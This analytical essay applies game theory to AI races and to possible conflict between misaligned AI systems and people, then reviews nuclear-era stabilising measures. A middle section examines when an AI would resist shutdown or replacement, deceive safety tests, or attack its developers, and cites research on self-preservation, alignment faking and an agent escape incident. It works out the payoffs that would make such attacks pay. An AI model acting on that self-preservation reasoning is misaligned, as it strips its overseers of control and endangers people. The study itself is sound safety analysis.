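Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor, and that stopping it is self-defence. They suggest that governments could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. They admit that few people see it this way now, but expect opinion to change as governments learn what is at stake.

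For now, most of the world would see a state that attacked a foreign company's data centre as the aggressor, though opinion may well change. The state would also have little evidence to justify an early attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war altogether and relies instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that rational states will escalate whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, unless they find a way to cooperate. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. An escalation ladder would give it lesser steps to try before war.

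Root's game-theory models for RAND, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), support part of this view. When two states meet only once, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. The sabotage result fits Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states would sabotage each other by default, but both states might prefer a world without sabotage even if neither can reach it alone.

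A ladder also reduces the pressure to strike early only if the higher steps remain available. Suppose a state begins with a minor cyberattack. Its rival repairs the damage, improves its security and starts moving its work to protected sites. In a year, a serious attack may no longer be possible, so the state's advisers will argue for making one now. Israel's prime minister faced a similar deadline in 1981, when he wanted to bomb the Iraqi reactor before it started running. The minor attack could therefore create a new window for a serious one and determine when that window closes.

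Advice on protecting data centres conflicts. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading them out, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this work as a drastic escalation. Finished protection leaves a rival little to gain from an attack, so a rival that is considering one has a reason to act before the work is done.

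## Does a closing window push developers to deploy too early?

A government or company that fears losing a race can spend less time making its own AI safe instead of attacking a rival. It might release a model before anyone knows whether it is safe, or keep the model private but rely on it for important work, such as building the next one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

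### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

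A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the first team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose e = 1 and µ = 1, and two teams both know that one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level above 0.3, the weaker one can overtake it by dropping almost all of its own precautions, and has nothing to lose by trying. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.3. It wins, with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If its lead were only 0.1, that chance would be 90 percent. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is 67 percent.

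Now suppose that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But a disaster also becomes more likely by ε in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total if there are n teams. The two effects balance when:

s = µ/(en)

In the example, s is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. The same formulas give the other figures below.

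| Assumptions | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When all capabilities are known, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. The leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, which is close to the worst case in this model. But most of the figures in the table are for e = 1, which means that a disaster is no worse than losing to a rival. A government that thought uncontrolled AI might kill its whole population would consider a disaster worse.

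### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

One might expect a terrible enough disaster to make everyone careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if both sides would suffer equally. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it does harm D to each of them. The player that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are:

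Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected harm, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But deploying is worth more than zero only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the winner takes everything. A player prefers to lead if V is above 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile only if V is above 37.5. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 raises the threshold for worthwhile deployment to 262.5 but leaves the threshold for preferring to lead at 12.5.

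Under nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation makes waiting more attractive because a state that does not strike can expect to survive. But in Tan's model, waiting does not protect a developer from a rival's mistake.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If it believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, then with D, the harm from a disaster, at 100, going first reduces the expected harm by 10, enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. If D were 1,000, the reduction would be 100, so the players most afraid of a disaster may hurry the most.

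Tan also finds that perfect information can cause a last-minute rush to deploy. A follower that sees the leader is about to deploy may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. However, a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each player expects its rival to deploy. If V is 30 and nobody deploys, both players get 0, which is better than losing 6. A player that was sure its rival would wait would therefore wait too. Only a player that already expects its rival to deploy can leave the disaster out of its decision. Tan accepts this assumption because the model describes a race already under way. Two players could still both deploy out of mutual fear, much like Schelling's householder and burglar.

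### When self-interest favours a pause

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, treat the rival's speed as a choice. Two countries each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. Both countries will accelerate whatever the other does if:

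(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. When c is 10, each country accelerates, even though both would do better at the normal pace. When c is 20, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other incurs c whether or not it does the same.

The report also covers a race that lasts several rounds, in which AI brings some profit before AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. With c at 10, restraint is stable if a country earns over 6(1 − p)/p more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. That threshold is about 0.7 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the round, and 6 if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, at least while the prize for being first outweighs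 the added danger.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a country preferred to pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of losing control, C, against it. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. W is the winner's advantage, so a country that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W. The last variable, σ, is uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. Between equally capable countries, a mutual pause is stable if:

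C > W(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1

| W | σ | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone is worthwhile if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a country will pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, provided it thinks losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good. Uncertainty helps because it reduces how much racing improves a country's chance of winning. Against a paused rival, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

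When one country has a large lead, the leader can end up pausing while the follower races. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to take advantage of the pause.

Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium could be in a country's interest, but their "pause" is unusually attractive because it makes superintelligence perfectly safe and still lets one of the countries win. A real moratorium might do neither. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. This evidence about C is indirect, because a government can fear a disaster and still care more about winning.

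### Prizes, shared danger and secrecy

The models are more compatible than their conclusions make them seem. In all of them, restraint is easier when the winner gains less. The prospect of a worse shared disaster encourages restraint only if a country or company can expect its rival to hold back too, or if the danger is great enough to make pausing alone worthwhile.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three companies to try to separate the effect of the prize from that of shared danger. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If arriving early no longer helps any company win the prize,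 the period lasts 55 months and the chance is 12 percent. With a common limit on research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a published scenario, so the results are not forecasts. How companies respond to safety rules is more informative. If all companies had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

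The effect of information depends on whether rivals can respond to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the better company's AI gets ahead of safety research. The two companies do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing for ever if the rate of disaster from racing is above:

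(1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both companies advance at top speed. If safety research moves at half speed and profits would grow by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 5 percent a year. The companies might still race when the danger is somewhat above the threshold, because each fears that the other will. If the danger is high enough, restraint is the only stable outcome, even without an agreement.

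Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models until release, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. In their model, however, each team chooses a safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close cuts its precautions, and it has no later chance to reward the rival for slowing down.

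People may not calculate the danger the way any of these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. However, participants did not face a real catastrophe.

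### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, matched levels of AI capability with the protections each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on regular risk reports, outside reviewers and a public plan for safety work.

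Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It wrote in its announcement that if others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation.

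This is very close to Tan's argument about the player that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Gan's model also partly supports it, because in that model one company's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would. But any company that considers itself the most careful can make the same argument, even though only one of them can be the most careful.

Dropping a promise to pause is also different from releasing an unsafe model. The change gave Anthropic more freedom to continue, but it does not show that the old policy would have required a pause.

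OpenAI has since slowed down on its own, at least briefly. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this forced the company to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model the next month because of the model's possible hacking abilities, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By early September, OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

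That month Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that risk prevention needs time to catch up with capabilities. These events count against the idea that competition forces every company to deploy as soon as it can. But a company can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the kind of delay the models describe, which is long enough to lose the lead.

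### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than the released ones. They said many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

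OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

A company can gain from a model without releasing it. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for coding, for work done by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company that used such a model to speed up its research could protect its lead while appearing cautious to the public. The Hugging Face attack showed that an unreleased model can also harm outsiders.

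### Fear, profit or confidence

None of this shows why the companies acted this way. A company might continue because it fears a less careful rival, wants the profits, or believes its models are safe enough. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, blamed both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. These employees may know their companies well, but their fears are not evidence of what the executives intend, and people with strong concerns are more likely to talk to a reporter.

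Calls for caution are just as hard to interpret. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, so both companies needed to convince investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models were safe.

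Anthropic's response to a change in the competition would be better evidence. If rivals accepted a binding limit and Anthropic then slowed down too, its stated reason for dropping the commitment would be more convincing. If it looked for ways around the limit, profit or overconfidence would be a better explanation.

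## Could an AI system itself face a closing window?

An AI system could face a closing window of its own if it were *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. If such a system expects its developers to retrain, replace or shut it down within months, and any of these would stop it from achieving its goals, its best chance to act is now, like that of a declining state. The developers have a window too, because they can still control this system but expect later ones to be stronger and harder to control. Each side may therefore see a reason to act first.

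"Expect" and "want" describe only how a system predicts and behaves. The argument does not require it to be conscious.

### From conflicting goals to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between AI systems and people. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. The last condition matters because much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

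Goldstein expects AI systems' goals to conflict with people's because developers do not write those goals directly. They emerge from training, which can produce the wrong ones. Even a system with a harmless aim might compete with people for resources and independence, since more of either helps with almost any goal. The systems would have to act together to fight a war, but he doubts that they would need a government, because most wars today are civil wars and many copies of one system might coordinate well enough.

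Even then, both sides would do better to share what they were fighting over than to destroy part of it, so war would require something that prevents a bargain. One possibility is that both sides are too optimistic. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the total, and people think they have a 70 percent chance of winning while the AI systems think they have a 60 percent chance. War then looks worth 56 percent of the total to people and 48 percent to the systems. Those shares add up to 104 percent, so no division satisfies both.

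Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Nobody can convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, and people and AI have never fought one. Many people may also assume that an AI system can never be more than an obedient tool.

A bargain could also fail because power is shifting. AI improves, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and it may begin to improve itself. In Goldstein's account, humanity is the declining side and so has a motive for a preventive attack. AI systems that foresee this attack might strike first.

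This treats all present and future AI systems as one side, but an individual system's position depends on whether its successors will pursue its goals. If they will, it belongs to the rising side and does best to wait. If they won't, its position weakens even as AI as a whole grows stronger.

Some bargains would change the balance of power, since accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. That seems too pessimistic, because Fearon found that concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly, and people could allow small improvements under supervision. An off switch is harder to introduce gradually, since a reliable one gives people almost complete control at once.

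Goldstein's last obstacle affects how far a war would spread more than whether it would start. Enemies often limit a war by stopping at a line that both recognise, such as a river or the use of nuclear weapons. Schelling called these *focal points*. They work best when each side can spare the same kind of target, such as cities or civilians, but AI systems might have neither. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint makes sense only if a side thinks its enemy is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too.

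He suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. This would give them something to lose, but also a base that people did not control.

### Why a promise not to shut it down might fail

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask whether the law could prevent such a conflict. A company owns its AI systems and may delete them whenever it likes. If a system shares 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the company gains by replacing it, but everyone bears the risk that the system will fight back.

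They represent the conflict with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. An "attack" by people includes shutting a system down or retraining it, which companies do routinely.

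The numbers in the table are illustrative, but the conclusion depends on how they rank. A system that people can easily switch off would gain nothing by attacking, so the table describes only systems with a real chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening to punish a system would not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down might seem better. In the paper's example, people can still make a system with this right work for them, but the right raises the system's payoff from obeying to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. Both sides prefer this outcome, since the system would get 1,000 from a war and people would get 3,000 by leaving the system alone.

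This solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the system the 1,000 it needs and still keep 3,000 for themselves. People also give up something for as long as they respect the right, so a system might expect them to break their promise, especially if they thought it was becoming more powerful.

### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. For example, a system might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it wished. A court could enforce a small exchange like this, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the court might not survive if the promise were broken.

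In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. The calculation leaves out the lower value that people, and perhaps AI systems, place on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but it also limits what trade can ever be worth. If each exchange is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth:

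3/(1 − d)

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a side would have to value gains a year away at about 80 percent or more of today's, and with one a month, at more than 99 percent.

A system that expects its developers to replace it has an even stronger reason to discount the future. Suppose it makes ten exchanges a day and expects to last another 100 days. Its remaining 1,000 exchanges would be worth 3,000, less than the 5,000 it might gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges in their model only if there is no fixed last exchange, but a retirement date sets one. Trade could therefore keep the peace only if the system also had some protection against replacement. The right to sue might provide this, but peace would then again depend partly on a promise that people might break.

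People also have less to lose from attacking an AI system than the model implies, because it treats all AI systems as one player, so attacking one ends trade permanently. In practice, a company could shut down one system and trade with its successor, which might be a better partner. The gains from trade would give people a reason to keep *some* AI system running, but not necessarily the current one.

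Trust matters even if trade is worth more than an attack. A side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. If trade is worth 5,001, the side has to be almost certain that the other will trade.

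Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant these rights early, before any system could pose a serious threat. People would give up some profit by paying for work they could have had for free, which would give the system better evidence that they meant to cooperate.

Trade could also make a dangerous system richer and more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight, and would not give AI systems broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves. They add that without rights, conflict with a moderately powerful misaligned system is almost certain, so rights could at worst delay the conflict and make it more destructive. But that near-certainty comes from the payoff table, and if such a system would probably not attack even without rights, giving it property might increase the danger.

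The proposal also requires people to have something the system would buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system could be better than people at everything and still hire them, because its own time would be worth more on other tasks. The system would stop gaining from this trade if, for example, keeping people alive used energy that it valued more than their work.

They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does less to prevent conflict when one side expects the trade to end. Japan depended on imported oil in 1941, and the loss of that oil gave it a reason to attack.

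### Can attempts at control cause the conflict?

Many writers on AI risk worry that a system might pursue its assigned goal in a harmful way that its developers did not foresee. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that these writers have neglected the danger that a system might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the result might be all-out war. He concludes that the search for ways to control AI could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

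Totschnig's argument is a useful warning about control that only partly works. A system that people can threaten but not reliably stop has both a motive and an opportunity to attack. Giving up on control would not remove the motive, because people would still own the system's computers and could turn them off. Control that worked before a system became dangerous would remove the opportunity. The argument therefore counts most strongly against trying to impose control late, on a system that can already resist. A race makes such late attempts more likely, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists loss of control among the three main dangers of a race.

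### What has to be true of the system

A closing window gives an AI system a reason to attack only if the system has lasting goals, a forecast of its own future, some chance of success, and no bargain it can trust.

A goal that lasts only until the end of a task gives a system no reason to avoid replacement next year. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models used deception and tried to preserve themselves when this served a goal they had in that setting. They also cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues showing that models may hide unwanted goals during safety tests. These results show that models can act to protect a goal, but not that they keep the same goal across tasks for months.

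Even a lasting goal need not make a system resist replacement. A system whose goal is to cure a disease has no reason to resist a successor that will find the cure. If the successor puts only half as much of its effort into this goal but is three times as capable, it will make 1.5 times as much progress, so the older system has reason to accept replacement. Resistance makes sense mainly if the successor would drop the goal or work against it, or if the system values its own survival for its own sake. Developers usually replace a misaligned system because they want to change its goals, so this argument against resistance is weakest in the most dangerous cases.

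The system must also foresee what will happen to it. Finding out when it will be retired is easy, because companies announce retirement dates for old models publicly. Estimating when its developers will act and what goals its successor will have is harder. Salib and Goldstein point out that Anthropic's Claude already understands that it is an AI system, but this is only a first step towards such a forecast.

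They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic produced a misaligned version of Claude. The model decided to hide its real goal until it had passed its safety tests, so it could plan around at least one event in its own future. But the researchers created the misalignment on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce such a system.

The system also needs some chance of winning a conflict with people. Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak to compete with humanity, and give the example of GPT-4, which its owner could turn off instantly. That example is old, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have since described internal models that were very hard to contain in tests. Even so, escaping from a test or breaking into a computer network, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July, is much easier for a system than continuing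 to run once governments and companies notice and try to stop it.

The more a system would lose by failing, the higher the chance of success it needs before an attack is worthwhile. If it expects to get nothing after a shutdown, and success is worth 5,000, even a one-in-1,000 chance is worth taking. If it would get 500 by cooperating, it needs a chance of more than 10 percent. A bargain can therefore prevent an attack by offering less than the system might win. A developer could offer something much smaller than legal rights, such as keeping a retired system's files so that someone could run it again. But the system could not make the developer keep that promise once it had been shut down.

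## What narrowed the nuclear windows?

No court could make nuclear rivals keep their promises, so the measures that most reliably narrowed their windows of vulnerability were ones that required little trust. These measures made a first strike less useful or a false alarm less dangerous. Measures that relied on promises failed more often, though some lasted for decades.

### Forces that could survive an attack

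In the early 1950s the United States planned to fight a nuclear war with bombers that used overseas bases near the Soviet Union. This saved fuel but put the bombers within easy reach of a surprise attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, began studying the bases for the Air Force in 1951. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he estimated that the Soviet Union might hit nearby bases with 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver to the United States. The Air Force moved many bombers home and used the overseas bases mainly for refuelling, which made the force much less vulnerable.

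A government that wants to deter an attack has to count the weapons it would have left after one. Many people at the time thought deterrence was automatic once both sides had the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even a country with 10,000 nuclear missiles would be mad to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would have to survive first. Even if each one stood in a strong shelter at its own site, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

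Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets even if people have taken shelter. If 100 weapons each have a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, about 59 will destroy their targets. If their chance of surviving the attack is only 10 percent, about 7 will, and clearing every other hurdle without fail would raise that to only about 10.

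The simplest remedies, spreading bombers over more bases and keeping some in the air, did not help enough. More bases gave the enemy more targets to hit, but one missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy a squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Wohlstetter thought the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one or better, even allowing for missiles that failed or missed. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive too. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or 4 percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of the force was always flying. The Air Force kept some armed bombers in the air during the 1960s, but stopped after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material.

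Missiles in submarines and silos were harder to destroy. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, and the first Minuteman missiles entered service in October 1962. Wohlstetter expected the submarines to survive well, but he warned that orders might not reach them and that their small, inaccurate warheads might do little against people in shelters. By his estimate, five half-megaton weapons could kill half the population of an unprotected city of 900,000. It would take about 60 if the residents had strong shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if they had deep rock shelters. Neither superpower built enough shelters to test these estimates.

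Silos protected missiles only as long as the enemy's warheads were few or inaccurate. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* whether large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough to make deterrence stable. MIRVs later gave Americans a reason to doubt that they would be. Submarines gave more lasting protection, but the Soviet Union got it later because the US Navy could often track its noisy early submarines.

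Some new weapons made the problem worse. After Sputnik, the United States agreed to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, at exposed sites close to the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter, like Ellsberg, warned that such missiles might provoke an attack instead of deterring one. In 1962, Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey.

### Fewer false alarms and unauthorised launches

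Protecting a force can make an accident more likely. Wohlstetter warned that higher alert, dispersal and mobility all discouraged a deliberate attack but increased the risk of an unintended war.

For bombers, the Air Force reduced this risk with a procedure called fail-safe. Bombers could take off on an uncertain warning, but they turned back unless they received a further order to attack. The alternative was to have them attack unless they were recalled. Suppose that 100 bombers take off after a false alarm, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of missing a radio message. If they attack unless recalled, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one misses the recall and attacks. Under fail-safe, they all turn back. In a real attack, the same radio faults would stop only about one fail-safe bomber in 100. Missiles can't turn back, so a government has to be much surer before it launches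 them.

Someone without authority might also use a weapon. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960, they found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* for American nuclear weapons in NATO. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher commanders.

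A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also prevent an authorised one, if an attack has killed the people who hold the code. The US Navy worried about this because submarines are hard to reach by radio, and its missile submarines had no coded controls until the 1990s. Nobody has launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, either before 1962 or since, so it is hard to tell how much the locks helped.

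In an article on accidental war, Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had described how such a war might start more explicitly than analysts had. The Cuban crisis made the subject urgent. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, which opened that August. It carried written messages by teleprinter because officials thought spoken conversation would cause more misunderstandings. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, leaders used it to discuss a ceasefire and to explain the movements of American ships and aircraft.

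The hotline can't show whether a leader is telling the truth, and a false alarm may be over before anyone can draft a message. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. The hotline did not settle either case. People had a few minutes to question the warning, and a government can give them longer if its forces can survive an attack.

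### Seeing what the other side was building

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each superpower would let the other photograph it from the air. The Soviet government refused. Wohlstetter thought the plan would have done little to prevent a surprise attack anyway, because cameras could not "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet". A missile base may look the same from the air whether or not an attack is planned for the next day.

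Satellite photographs are good at showing long-term trends. A silo takes many months to build, so a government with satellites can spot a new missile force before it is ready and has less reason to act on a guess. American satellites had already ended the fear of a missile gap when, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide the weapons covered by their new agreements.

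The United States and the Soviet Union took longer to start exchanging data. In the first talks on strategic weapons, American negotiators supplied the figures for both countries, and a Soviet general asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians. By 1979 the two governments had agreed on a count of each side's launchers. A 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2006). It also required far more inspections, because a satellite can't count the warheads inside a missile.

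Better knowledge also helped anyone planning an attack. Satellite images that showed how many silos a country had also showed where they were, so they reduced exaggerated fears about the future but made land-based missiles easier to target. This was much less dangerous for a country that could retaliate from submarines.

Governments can also withdraw this access. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, including the inspections and data exchanges. The treaty, the last one limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Russia and the United States still have satellites, so they have mostly lost detail about each other's forces rather than the ability to notice a large build-up.

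### The Baruch Plan and the rejection of preventive war

While only the United States had the bomb, it could have made its lead less frightening by giving up the bomb or promising not to use it. It offered to give up the bomb in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

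The American report behind the plan proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and it would still need time to make bombs. Negotiators with Iran later relied on the same idea.

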